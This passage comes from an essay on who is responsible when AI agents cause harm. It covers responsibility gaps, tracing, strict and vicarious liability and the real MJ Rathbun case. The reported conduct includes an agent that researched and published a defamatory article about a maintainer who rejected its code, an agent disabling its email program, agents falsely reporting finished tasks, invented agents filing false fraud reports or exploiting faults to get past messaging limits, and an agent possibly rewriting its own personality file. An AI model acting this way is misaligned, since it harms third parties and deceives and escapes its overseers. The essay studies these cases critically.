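The philosopher David Lewis called causation "sensitive" when the effect depends on the cause but would not have followed if other circumstances had been different. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, develops the idea from Lewis's example. Lewis writes a strong letter of reference that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have got it takes a different job, displacing someone else, and so on. Several of these people marry partners they would not otherwise have met and have children, who eventually die. Without the letter those children would never have existed, so on Lewis's theory of causation the letter caused their deaths. But many small changes in circumstances would have broken the link. By contrast, if someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, only something remarkable will prevent the death.

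Woodward argues that people treat highly sensitive causes as unusual or defective. When judging sensitivity, he gives little weight to changes that depart far from the actual situation. A thrown rock would still break a bottle on a slightly warmer day or with a slightly weaker throw, so the link is robust, even though a steel wall in front of the bottle would save it. Suppose instead that Suzy scratches her nose, and the bottle breaks because Billy had promised to throw a rock at it if she did. The link between her scratch and the broken bottle is sensitive, because it would not exist if Billy had gone home or had never made the promise.

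Woodward denies that a causal chain's sensitivity depends on its length. A shooting causes death through damage to the heart, loss of circulation and lack of oxygen to the brain. Listing these stages makes the chain look longer, but the link between the shot and the death is as robust as before. Short chains can also be fragile. Sensitivity explains the appeal of Moore's Caesar example without counting events as he does, because a great many small changes over two thousand years would have prevented that particular lost sale.

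Woodward's claim is about how people judge causes, and it does not follow that blame should depend on sensitivity. If Suzy knows about Billy's promise and scratches her nose to get the bottle broken, she is about as much to blame as if she had thrown the rock. Sensitivity excuses people mainly because they usually cannot know that the unlikely conditions are in place, so it does not excuse an operator who does know.

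### Twenty steps, with and without detours

Some arithmetic shows how sensitivity applies to an AI agent. Suppose that each step in a chain has a 0.95 probability of leading to the next, that the steps are independent, and that any failure ends the attempt. Two steps both succeed with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, while twenty all succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. On these assumptions, the long chain is much more fragile, which gives some support to the decision claim.

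But an AI agent does not usually stop when something blocks it. If an email bounces, the agent looks for another address. Suppose the agent has one alternative at each step, and the alternative also works with probability 0.95, regardless of why the first attempt failed. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9975, and all twenty succeed with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 0.95.

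| Chance of reaching the end | Two steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops when a step fails | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| The agent has one alternative at each step | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The long chain with alternatives is more reliable than the short chain without them. The agent's freedom to choose its own route makes the result likely, although that freedom was supposed to separate the operator from the result. On a measure like Kaiserman's, which depends on how close a cause comes to being sufficient, that freedom would increase the firm's contribution.

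The same figures show why a surprising route is weak evidence of a surprising result. The agent completes all twenty steps without a detour only 36% of the time, but it reaches the end 95% of the time, so about 62% of its successes involve at least one detour. A manager could usually predict where the agent would end up, but not the exact route it would take.

These numbers overstate the agent's chances because real alternatives are not independent. If the email provider suspends the firm's account, every plan that relies on email fails at once. More persistence can make up for some of this, but no number of attempts will succeed if an obstacle blocks every plan.

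The calculation applies most directly to the goal the operator assigned, which in the invoice case is payment. The false accusation is a means to that goal. If one way of getting the money fails, the agent will look for others, but if the debtor pays after a polite reminder, it has no reason to look for ways to hurt her. The accusation becomes likely when the harmless methods have failed and the agent has no rule against the harmful ones. Reminders were unlikely to work on a debtor with a broken oven. If her employer's inbox had then rejected the agent's message, the fraud hotline would have been an obvious next step for an agent still trying to pressure her.

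An accidental side effect usually has no such force behind it. Suppose the agent opens an old page on a local charity's website while looking for the debtor's address, and triggers a fault that deletes the charity's list of donors. If the page had failed to load, the agent would have searched somewhere else and the list would have survived, because nothing in the task would have sent the agent back to delete it. The firm still caused the loss, but through a fragile link, and unless it had reason to know about such faults, it is much less to blame for the loss than for the accusation.

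Some side effects are robust, however, because almost every route to the goal produces them. Morris did not want his worm to crash computers, but a program that copied itself so often would overload machines whichever ones it reached first. If the invoice agent sends thousands of automated requests to small websites wherever it searches, some of those sites will probably go offline, even though that doesn't help the agent collect a debt.

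The firm can change these probabilities before it starts the agent. If it had made the agent stop and ask a person whenever a debtor disputed a bill, the dispute over the broken oven would have stopped the agent before it contacted the employer. If the firm leaves out such a rule because it wants an agent that keeps trying, it has good reason to expect the agent to find a way around the debtor's refusal.

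## The killer robot argument: can an operator be blamed for what a machine chose?

Michael Moore's defence of operators depends on distance along a causal chain. A better-known defence is that it seems unfair to blame operators for a machine's choice if they could neither predict nor control it. Philosophers developed this argument for robots and autonomous weapons, but it applies to anyone who hands decisions to a machine. It is the most direct support for the claim that intermediate decisions reduce the operator's responsibility.

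### Machines that keep learning

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator how a machine will behave, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house with one is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns fits neither case:

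1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on.
3. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can therefore predict what it will do in a particular situation, so neither has enough control over some of its actions.
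4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Society therefore faces a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer cannot remove such mistakes, because the lift learns by making them. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

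Some current AI agents fit the second step well. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging accounts and a lasting memory, and they could rewrite their own instruction files. One agent, faced with a conflict over keeping information confidential, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program, which few owners would have predicted.

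The third step is weaker, because blame does not require a guarantee of what will happen. In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that engineers can predict such machines statistically. He answers that a figure such as "97% of lifts perform close to their best" does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. That is true, but a driver who overtakes on a blind bend also has only a rough idea of the odds, and other people blame her for accepting them.

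He comes closest to claiming that elapsed time dilutes responsibility when he notes that a software agent operates out of its creator's sight, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. This excuses a creator who had no way to monitor the agent, but not the invoice firm, which could have opened the log on any day.

### The surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not mistaken them for a legitimate target. It knows the situation and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. His argument runs as follows:

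1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Nor are they responsible if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own targets, because her orders influenced its choice but did not determine it.
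4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can undergo punishment, and responsibility makes no sense without the possibility of punishment.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly be responsible for the soldiers' deaths.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

The first step rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow argues that if nobody has to answer for killing people, the army treats them "like vermin". He accepts that an army could simply declare the commander responsible, but thinks it would then risk punishing her for something she did not control.

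An operator should be wary of relying on this argument, because it concludes that the machine should not be used. If nobody could fairly be blamed for what a machine does, that is a reason not to switch it on, and anyone who knows this and does so anyway has done something wrong. A debt-collection firm might reply that this reasoning applies only to machines that kill, but outsiders who never agreed to deal with the firm's agent also have some claim to have someone answer for the harm it does them.

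The argument depends mostly on its third step. Sparrow considers a comparison with long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. He concedes that this comparison might be close enough if "autonomous" meant only "unpredictable", so he gives little support to the novelty claim. In his view, an autonomous agent's actions must also originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. The more this is true of a machine, the less responsible its programmers and commanders are. The kind of decision the machine makes excuses them, so a single decision could be enough.

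He does not claim that any existing weapon meets this standard. He expects future weapons to resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers seems to weaken his argument. Few people would think a warlord less to blame for a massacre because the ten-year-olds he armed had picked the victims. Giving such decisions to someone who cannot bear responsibility for them looks like an additional wrong. Sparrow could answer that the warlord is to blame for arming the children and not for each death. But then somebody is still seriously to blame, and the only open question is what they are to blame for.

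### What autonomy removes

Both arguments depend on the premise that autonomy removes the control that blame requires. This premise is plausible for control over each particular act, but much less plausible for the general control that the invoice firm kept over its agent.

The agent also lacks the kind of autonomy Sparrow means. He contrasts an autonomous agent with one whose actions serve the ends of others, and the invoice agent lied to recover the firm's money.

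### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines when a commander controls an outcome. She controls it if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and in none of them if she did not.

Suppose an operator sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, with no radio contact during the mission. In slightly different conditions the drone would have attacked another target or none, so she does not control whether it bombs a particular column. She does control whether people in the region face a risk of being bombed, since the drone is there only because of her order.

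Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would accept his lack of control over which victim dies as an excuse. Most commanders, unlike the killer, do not have bad intentions, so Himmelreich gives a second example, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. She has to answer for taking the risk, which means explaining her decision and perhaps apologising. Whether she also deserves blame depends on factors like the evidence she had and the duties of her role.

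This account turns on three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control the particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Philosophers who use a weaker definition of control can reject the first claim. Those who think luck can affect how much blame people deserve reject the second. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds the commander responsible for imposing the risk. By the same reasoning, the invoice firm is responsible for exposing debtors to the risk of false accusations, and another firm that ran the same risk without harming anyone is just as responsible. This fits the common view that a drunk driver who hits no one is as reckless as one who hits someone, though the debtor may find it unsatisfying.

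The number of decisions does not weaken this kind of control. The firm has as much control over whether four hundred unreviewed messages go out as over whether one does. It also has more control than the commander, because it can stop its agent at any time, while she cannot recall her drone.

Novel behavior is a harder problem. Himmelreich thinks any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes attack the wrong people because it has a false belief or a bad goal. But he leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. An operator whose agent did something bizarre could argue that the outcome was too improbable to count.

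*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a 2026 essay on military AI, also resists the idea of a gap. It argues that human decisions in battle have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Such a record gives investigators evidence against a commander and does not absolve her. According to the essay, the ethical problem is behaviour that is too unpredictable, which is a reason for caution before deployment.

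### Supervising a machine

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, questions whether such machines act alone. He accepts that a self-driving car or military robot pursues goals and follows rules, but notes that people set those goals, supervise the machine and can stop it. He therefore sees its actions as part of a collaboration that people lead. In his example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to give orders, but the adult is clearly the one to blame.

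He adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse. Someone who uses a device she knows to be dangerous can be responsible for the harm it does, even if its behaviour depends on a random process. Nyholm thinks the hard question is usually which person is responsible. He suggests asking who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. In the invoice case, most of the answers point to the firm, although the developer probably understands the agent better.

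The objection that a machine cannot really collaborate, because it shares no goals with anyone, would not help the operator much. If the machine is not a collaborator, it looks like an instrument, and people are responsible for how they use instruments.

Unlike the adult in the bank, however, the invoice firm's manager was not watching. Nyholm's commanders supervise partly by withdrawing a robot that performs badly, which comes too late to help the first person it harms. Supervisors also need accurate information. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A manager who reads only the agent's summaries may believe she is supervising it while learning very little about what it does.

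Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could open if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it. Even then, someone may be to blame for how they lost control.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she could have decided not to drink before driving. Tracing bases blame for the crash on that earlier decision. Applied to AI agents, it bases blame for the harm on the operator's decision to deploy, even if the operator had no control over the harmful act.

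Holly Smith examined a version of this problem in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In her example, a doctor neglects to read a medical journal that describes the danger of giving premature babies too much oxygen. He later gives a premature baby too much, thinking it the best treatment, and damages the baby's eyes. Smith called his failure to read the journal a "benighting act", meaning one that leaves a person more ignorant than he should be. The later mistake is a known risk of that failure, since doctors read journals in large part to avoid such mistakes.

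A manager who decides not to read an agent's log also commits a benighting act, and she can repeat it every day of a month-long run.

Manuel Vargas raised a serious objection to tracing in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). His best-known example is Jeff, a middle-aged manager who lays off his employees cruelly and thoughtlessly. Jeff's callousness is now second nature, so a tracing theorist has to look for the moment when he acquired it. At fifteen, he deliberately made himself into a jerk because jerks at his school were popular with girls. No fifteen-year-old could have foreseen how this would affect the way he laid people off decades later. Yet most people still blame Jeff. Vargas concluded that tracing often cannot justify the blame people confidently assign.

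John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in "The Truth about Tracing" (2009) that Vargas was asking the young Jeff to foresee too much. In their view, it was enough that Jeff could foresee treating some people badly, at some point, because of the character he was creating, even if he could not foresee the redundancies.

Their answer resembles Abungu's proposal for American courts and is open to the same objection, that any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. But "treating some people badly" is not an arbitrary description, because the prospect of treating people badly is what made it wrong to choose to become a jerk. If Jeff's adolescent vanity had instead led him to buy a motorcycle, and its fuel tank had exploded and injured a neighbour, nobody would trace blame for the explosion to his vanity, even though he could have foreseen in the abstract that his choices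 might someday hurt someone. A good rule for tracing is therefore close to the harm-within-the-risk test in tort law.

That rule also protects operators whose earlier choice was reasonable, because blame can be traced only to a wrong choice.

### The operator who expected a surprise

Many operators know that their agent might surprise them but cannot say how. Vargas's objection would excuse them if they had to predict the particular surprise. On Fischer and Tognazzini's answer, a general expectation can be enough, but its effect depends on what the operator did about it. Three versions of the invoice firm show the difference:

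| What the firm did | What the agent did | Can blame be traced to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| It gave the agent open access to email and the web, and reviewed nothing | It filed a false report on the employer's fraud hotline | Yes, because false statements to outsiders are a main reason why such access was careless |
| It allowed messages only to the debtors' own addresses, and tested that limit | It used an unknown software fault to write to the employer | No, unless running the agent at all was too risky |
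| It set the same limit but ignored alerts that the agent was trying to get round it | It used the same fault to write to the employer | Yes, because ignoring the alerts was careless |

All three firms knew that a surprise was possible. That was reason enough to take precautions that guard against many routes to harm at once, such as narrow permissions, spending limits and an automatic stop when the agent tries something outside its task. If the firm with open access says it knew the agent might do something strange but not what, that statement therefore counts more against it than for it.

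The second firm has a much better defence. It knew that its limit might fail, but every careful driver also knows that she might hit someone. A critic would have to show that the remaining risk was too great for the purpose, which would be easier if the agent was chasing ninety unpaid bills than finding beds for emergency patients.

Sometimes the agent changes after the operator has taken precautions. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, discuss agents that security teams use to find weaknesses in computer systems by trying to break into them. They imagine a toolmaker who adds the best available safeguards to keep such an agent away from systems outside its assignment. Later, the user replaces the underlying language model with a more capable one, or the model's provider upgrades it. The new model bypasses the safeguards in a way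 nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

Happe and colleagues argue that blaming the toolmaker would backdate accountability to a time when the toolmaker had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent the harm. The case is different for a user who chose the new model, because switching models was a fresh decision and a chance to repeat the tests. A user whose provider upgraded the model without warning in the middle of a long run has a stronger excuse, though that excuse weakens if such upgrades are routine.

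### Answering for harm without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame but argue that people can still be responsible in another way. The broadest version of this view is Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, which concerns harms that result from many small actions, none of them wrong in itself. Under this theory, as Happe and colleagues explain it, everyone whose actions were causally relevant is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, although good reasons can override the default.

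On this theory, adding another developer or data supplier to the chain adds another fully responsible party without diluting the operator's responsibility. But if "responsible" meant "blameworthy", the theory would be far too harsh, since even the shop that sold the manager her laptop might need an excuse to escape blame. Floridi called this "faultless responsibility", and it makes more sense as a way to give everyone involved a reason to prevent a repetition. Happe and colleagues likewise separate a toolmaker's causal contribution from blame, and think unforeseeability weakens only the case for blame.

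In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener proposes a narrower test. A person is morally answerable for a harm, even if she is not at fault, when she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The child's parents can demand an explanation. "I did my best, but I failed" may be a sufficient answer, but a driver who shrugged and called the death bad luck would show them contempt.

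Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility with AI, not a gap. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the people who may have to answer for it include software engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users. Even if the invoice firm had been careful, it would have to explain itself to the debtor, because it started the agent and had a duty to protect outsiders from it.

Other philosophers deny that the lorry driver is responsible at all, since the accident reflects no bad judgement and gives him no reason to drive differently. They can still agree that he should speak to the parents, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call this duty "responsibility". Kiener describes his argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof.

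Answerability meets part of Sparrow's concern, though it does not give a war crimes court anyone to punish. He thought the relatives of dead soldiers deserve to know who was responsible and why the soldiers died, and a commander who is answerable can tell them at least some of this.

People may also be able to take on responsibility that they would not otherwise have. In a later book, Kiener (2025) explores whether taking responsibility is a power like giving consent. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm their systems cause even when they are not to blame, because they are morally entangled with what those systems do. Such commitments can create duties to explain and repair, but not culpability, because a manager does not become careless by announcing that she takes full responsibility.

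### Gaps that may be worth having

The philosopher John Danaher accepts that machines will create some gaps in responsibility. He first drew attention to a "retribution gap". People who suffer harm usually want to see someone punished, but when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. One danger is that they will punish a scapegoat.

Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps have value. Some choices, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator, are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A person who makes many such choices may feel heavy guilt, and handing some of them to a machine could relieve it. The argument hardly applies to the invoice firm, which faced no tragic choice and could have told its agent not to contact employers.

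### Whether blameless operators should pay

An operator may owe compensation even if she deserves no blame. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains why this is hard to justify under *corrective justice*, the theory that tort law makes people repair the losses they wrongfully cause. If a machine's learning leads to harm that nobody can trace to a wrongful act by its designer, manufacturer or user, the theory seems to leave a blameless victim to bear the loss, with no one to claim from.

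Strict liability would avoid this by basing the duty to pay on the activity. On Huberman's account, it covers only harms that fall within the risk the activity adds to those people ordinarily impose on each other. The main argument for strict liability is that it is fair, because the firm chose to use the agent and keeps the money it recovers, while the debtor gained nothing from its use.

The main argument against strict liability is also about fairness. Two equally careful firms may run identical agents, and only the unlucky one will have to pay. Nyholm describes a response that Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin developed for self-driving cars. They argue that since all users create similar risks, all should contribute to accident costs through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims without ruining any single user who had bad luck.

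The case for such a pool is weaker when firms create unequal risks. A firm that lets its agent write to anyone for a month creates more risk than one that approves every message, so equal contributions would make the careful firm subsidise the careless one. Insurers could charge more for wider permissions and less review. They could also recover money from a firm that had ignored clear warnings, so that the firm would still pay for its carelessness after the victim had been compensated.

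## The agent that attacked a software maintainer: days of operation with little supervision

In February 2026 a real AI agent did much of what the invoice agent does in the invented case. It published an article attacking the character of a software maintainer who had got in the way of its task. Its operator later described, anonymously, how little supervision it had.

The man was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues tested. It used GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to propose a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a person who understands the change to vouch for any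 new code. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had also written up this task to give beginners an easy first contribution. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's first post about the incident, includes extracts. The agent had searched the web for personal information about him. It claimed that he had rejected the code out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, writing "Judge the code, not the coder", as quoted in Willison's (2026) note, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

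Shambaugh worked out from GitHub's records that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and posted an apology before the 59 hours were over, but the attack stayed online. The agent was still running six days after publishing it.

Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would have been because he knew how such agents worked. He spent hours that same day writing a public reply. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its article but not to his reply.

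### What the operator said, and what nobody can check

The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, blog frequently about its work, and schedule almost all of this itself. Their messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent told them about a comment on one of its submissions, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they wrote only "you should act more professional".

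They also released the agent's personality file. OpenClaw keeps a file called SOUL.md that describes the character the language model should play. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and said everything else was "fair game".

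The agent could edit this file, and the standard OpenClaw version includes an invitation to edit it. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh considers it possible that the operator wrote the file roughly as it stands, and mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" do look human. He also considers it possible that the agent made itself more combative through many small edits, perhaps influenced by what it read on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

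He also estimates the odds of three explanations for the attack itself:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it | What it would mean for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and made no further attacks | At most, they were careless |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | They could message the agent throughout, waited six days to come forward and stayed anonymous | They attacked Shambaugh deliberately |
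| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted it in an ordinary chat | 5% | Nobody had reported such an attack before, and many people pose as agents on Moltbook | No autonomous decision came between the person and the harm |

The activity records are better evidence that software was running than that nobody was directing it. An operator could have typed an order to retaliate in a few seconds, and the agent would then have done the research and writing at the same inhuman speed. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well retaliate this way unprompted, but notes that prompting one to do so is also trivial.

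No outsider has seen all of the operator's messages or the full history of the personality file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. The operator claimed to have switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent posted its own copy of the personality file, which matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could have arranged that. The operator's statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", which is probably a slip for "did not".

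Shambaugh argues that the exact story matters little because personal attacks are now easy to produce, whichever explanation is right. That is reasonable when judging how dangerous these agents are. But the explanation matters when judging the operator's culpability, because one of the first two implies carelessness and the other implies malice.

### Where the operator went wrong

If the operator's account is true, they never decided to hurt anyone, and any blame has to rest on how they configured the agent, what they told it, what they did not read and how long they left it running.

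The personality file alone is weak grounds for seriously blaming the operator. It is rude but not malicious, and Shambaugh stresses how ordinary it looks beside the elaborate prompts people normally use to get past a model's safeguards. It was careless mainly because the agent also had a public blog. An agent instructed never to back down, and to write often about its dealings with other programmers, is likely to write something nasty about one of them sooner or later.

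The operator also ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep it from leaking their personal data. That was sensible, but it means they expected some kind of trouble and took precautions only to protect themselves.

If the agent wrote the worst lines of the file, the operator is less to blame for those lines, but still let the agent rewrite its own character without checking the result. The file required the agent to tell its user about any change. In that case, either the agent failed to do so or the operator ignored what it reported.

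The operator's instruction, "You respond, dont ask me", is harder to excuse. The invoice firm would have had to set up an approval step, but this agent was already bringing comments to its operator, who told it to stop. Nobody knows whether the agent reported Shambaugh's refusal before it wrote the attack. If it did and got the usual answer, the operator gave up an excellent chance to prevent the harm, which required reading only one comment. If it didn't, the operator's earlier replies may be the reason.

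The run began in the evening and the attack came eight hours later, so the operator may well have been asleep. Nobody has a duty to watch a blogging agent all night, but the operator could have made it save its articles as drafts until morning. The delay would have done no harm, since no bug fix depended on the blog. The operator's blame for what happened overnight therefore comes from choosing to let the agent publish without review. The operator kept track of the agent by reading its blog, so the people it wrote about could read its posts at least as soon as the operator could.

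Once the agent had reported the reaction to its article, the operator was in the position of someone who has created a danger, noticed it and not stopped it. The operator told the agent to be more professional, but this did not take the article down. A later comment by the agent suggests that the operator also told it to stop arguing with maintainers, though Shambaugh warns that the comment is confused. An operator can delete what an agent has published and switch the agent off, contrary to the argument in the same comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

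The earlier the operator learned of the attack, the more of the six days counts against them, but they did not say when they learned of it. Leaving the article online probably did more damage than leaving the agent running, because the agent attacked nobody else. But the agent kept submitting code to other projects, whose maintainers might also have refused it. If the operator knew how the agent had treated Shambaugh, they were taking an obvious risk that it would attack those maintainers too.

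The operator's long absence does not excuse any of this, because the operator could have been there and was exchanging messages with the agent while choosing to know very little. Shambaugh describes people who start OpenClaw agents and come back in a week to see what they have done. Someone could do that with a fairly clear conscience if the agent could only submit bug fixes, since the maintainers would review each one before accepting it, but only the operator was in a position to review the blog.

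A better defence is that the attack was new. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of an agent outside a laboratory attacking someone's reputation to get its way, so the operator could hardly have predicted a researched article about one maintainer's psychology. But the operator could have predicted abusive posts about people who rejected the agent's code, and the same approval step would have caught either.

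### Departures within the job and ventures outside it

If MJ Rathbun had been a human employee, its employer might have had to pay damages under *vicarious liability*. This rule makes employers responsible for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. An AI agent is not an employee, so the rule applies to operators only by analogy, but it is the law's most developed treatment of workers who depart from their instructions.

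The classic statement comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834). A driver who had gone out of his way to visit a friend knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London with a horse and cart. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable for a servant who strays from his route while on the master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not for one who was "going on a frolic of his own". Lawyers now call a minor departure a *detour* and a major one a *frolic*.

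The UK Supreme Court relied on Parke's distinction in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). The supermarket had given an employee named Skelton the task of sending payroll data to its auditors. He kept a private copy and put it on the internet about eight weeks later to harm the company. The court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable to the staff whose data he had leaked. The judges accepted that the task and the leak were close in time and linked by an unbroken causal chain, but thought that neither fact was enough to make the supermarket liable. They gave much more weight to whether Skelton was acting on his employer's business or for "purely personal reasons".

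The court discussed two petrol station cases that show the difference. In one, an attendant followed a customer to his car, ordered him never to come back and assaulted him. The employer was liable because the attendant was claiming to act for the business, however badly. In the other, an attendant punched a customer who said he would report him to his employer. The employer was not liable because the punch was an act of personal vengeance.

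The agent, MJ Rathbun, linked to its article from the rejected pull request and demanded that matplotlib judge the code. If the pressure had worked, matplotlib would have accepted the kind of contribution the operator wanted. Blogging about its dealings on GitHub was also part of the agent's job. Although the article reads like personal vengeance, with its talk of prejudice and fiefdoms, a human assistant who did the same would probably have been on a detour, and the employer would have been liable.

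The employer could still argue that the method was too extreme. *Kasner v. Gage*, an American case, quotes a rule that when an employee competes for business on an employer's behalf, the employer is liable for wrongs meant for its benefit, unless the employee used an "extraordinary or outrageous method". This exception gives the novelty claim some support, though it would be an awkward argument for someone whose agent had a file that listed nearly everything as "fair game".

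An employer is not liable for a wrong a worker commits on a true frolic, but it can still be liable for its own carelessness, as the Home Office could be when the borstal trainees escaped.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, adapts these rules to AI agents, starting from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. Each person intends that they act jointly, fits their own plan to the other's, adjusts to what the other does and stays committed, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Yao does not believe current AI agents meet these conditions. But the agents behave enough like planning partners that users trust them and check them less, and harm can follow when an agent's actions depart from what the user had in mind.

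Yao therefore distinguishes pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and divides joint planning according to who chooses the goal or plan:

| Interaction | Example | Nearest human relationship | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person runs a web search | None needed | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent books a flight | Client and independent contractor | Whoever gave the agent dangerous powers without limits, and the user if they approved the means |
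| Joint planning: the agent recommends and the person acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional and consultant | The professional for failing to check, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot starts to encourage self-harm without any prompting | Employer and employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict liability |

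To classify a harmful step, a court would check the agent's log for whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as harming a third party, without asking for confirmation. An unauthorised act is still joint planning if the chain connects it to the person's goal, but an agent that has substituted its own goal has drifted.

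Yao divides the MJ Rathbun case into stages. When the operator told the agent to fix bugs and blog, this was joint planning. When the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, it moved towards drift. Publishing the attack was again a joint planning problem, because the agent took a step with legal consequences that nobody had confirmed. Yao thinks the operator is more likely to be liable if they knowingly gave the agent a lot of freedom or disregarded signs of trouble. But the main liability may fall on whoever developed or deployed the system, if it let the agent publish such an attack without review.

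The middle stage is doubtful under Yao's own test. The operator set a goal, and shaming a maintainer into accepting code is an ugly but recognizable way to pursue it. Nobody can be sure without the log, but the agent's public comments suggest that it was pursuing the assigned goal by bad means more than that it had adopted a new one.

Yao's treatment of users who switch off safeguards fits this operator better. Someone who knowingly lets an agent act without confirmation takes on a larger share of the fault. But permission to send replies does not include permission to invent damaging facts about people, and a system that operates as if it did is still defective.

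The framework is less helpful for identifying the developer. Yao often moves liability from the user to the company that built the agent, but no single company built MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw is free software that anyone can modify. The operator chose the models, set up the accounts, ordered the blog and removed the human check. On Yao's reasoning, much of the developer's responsibility should fall on the operator.

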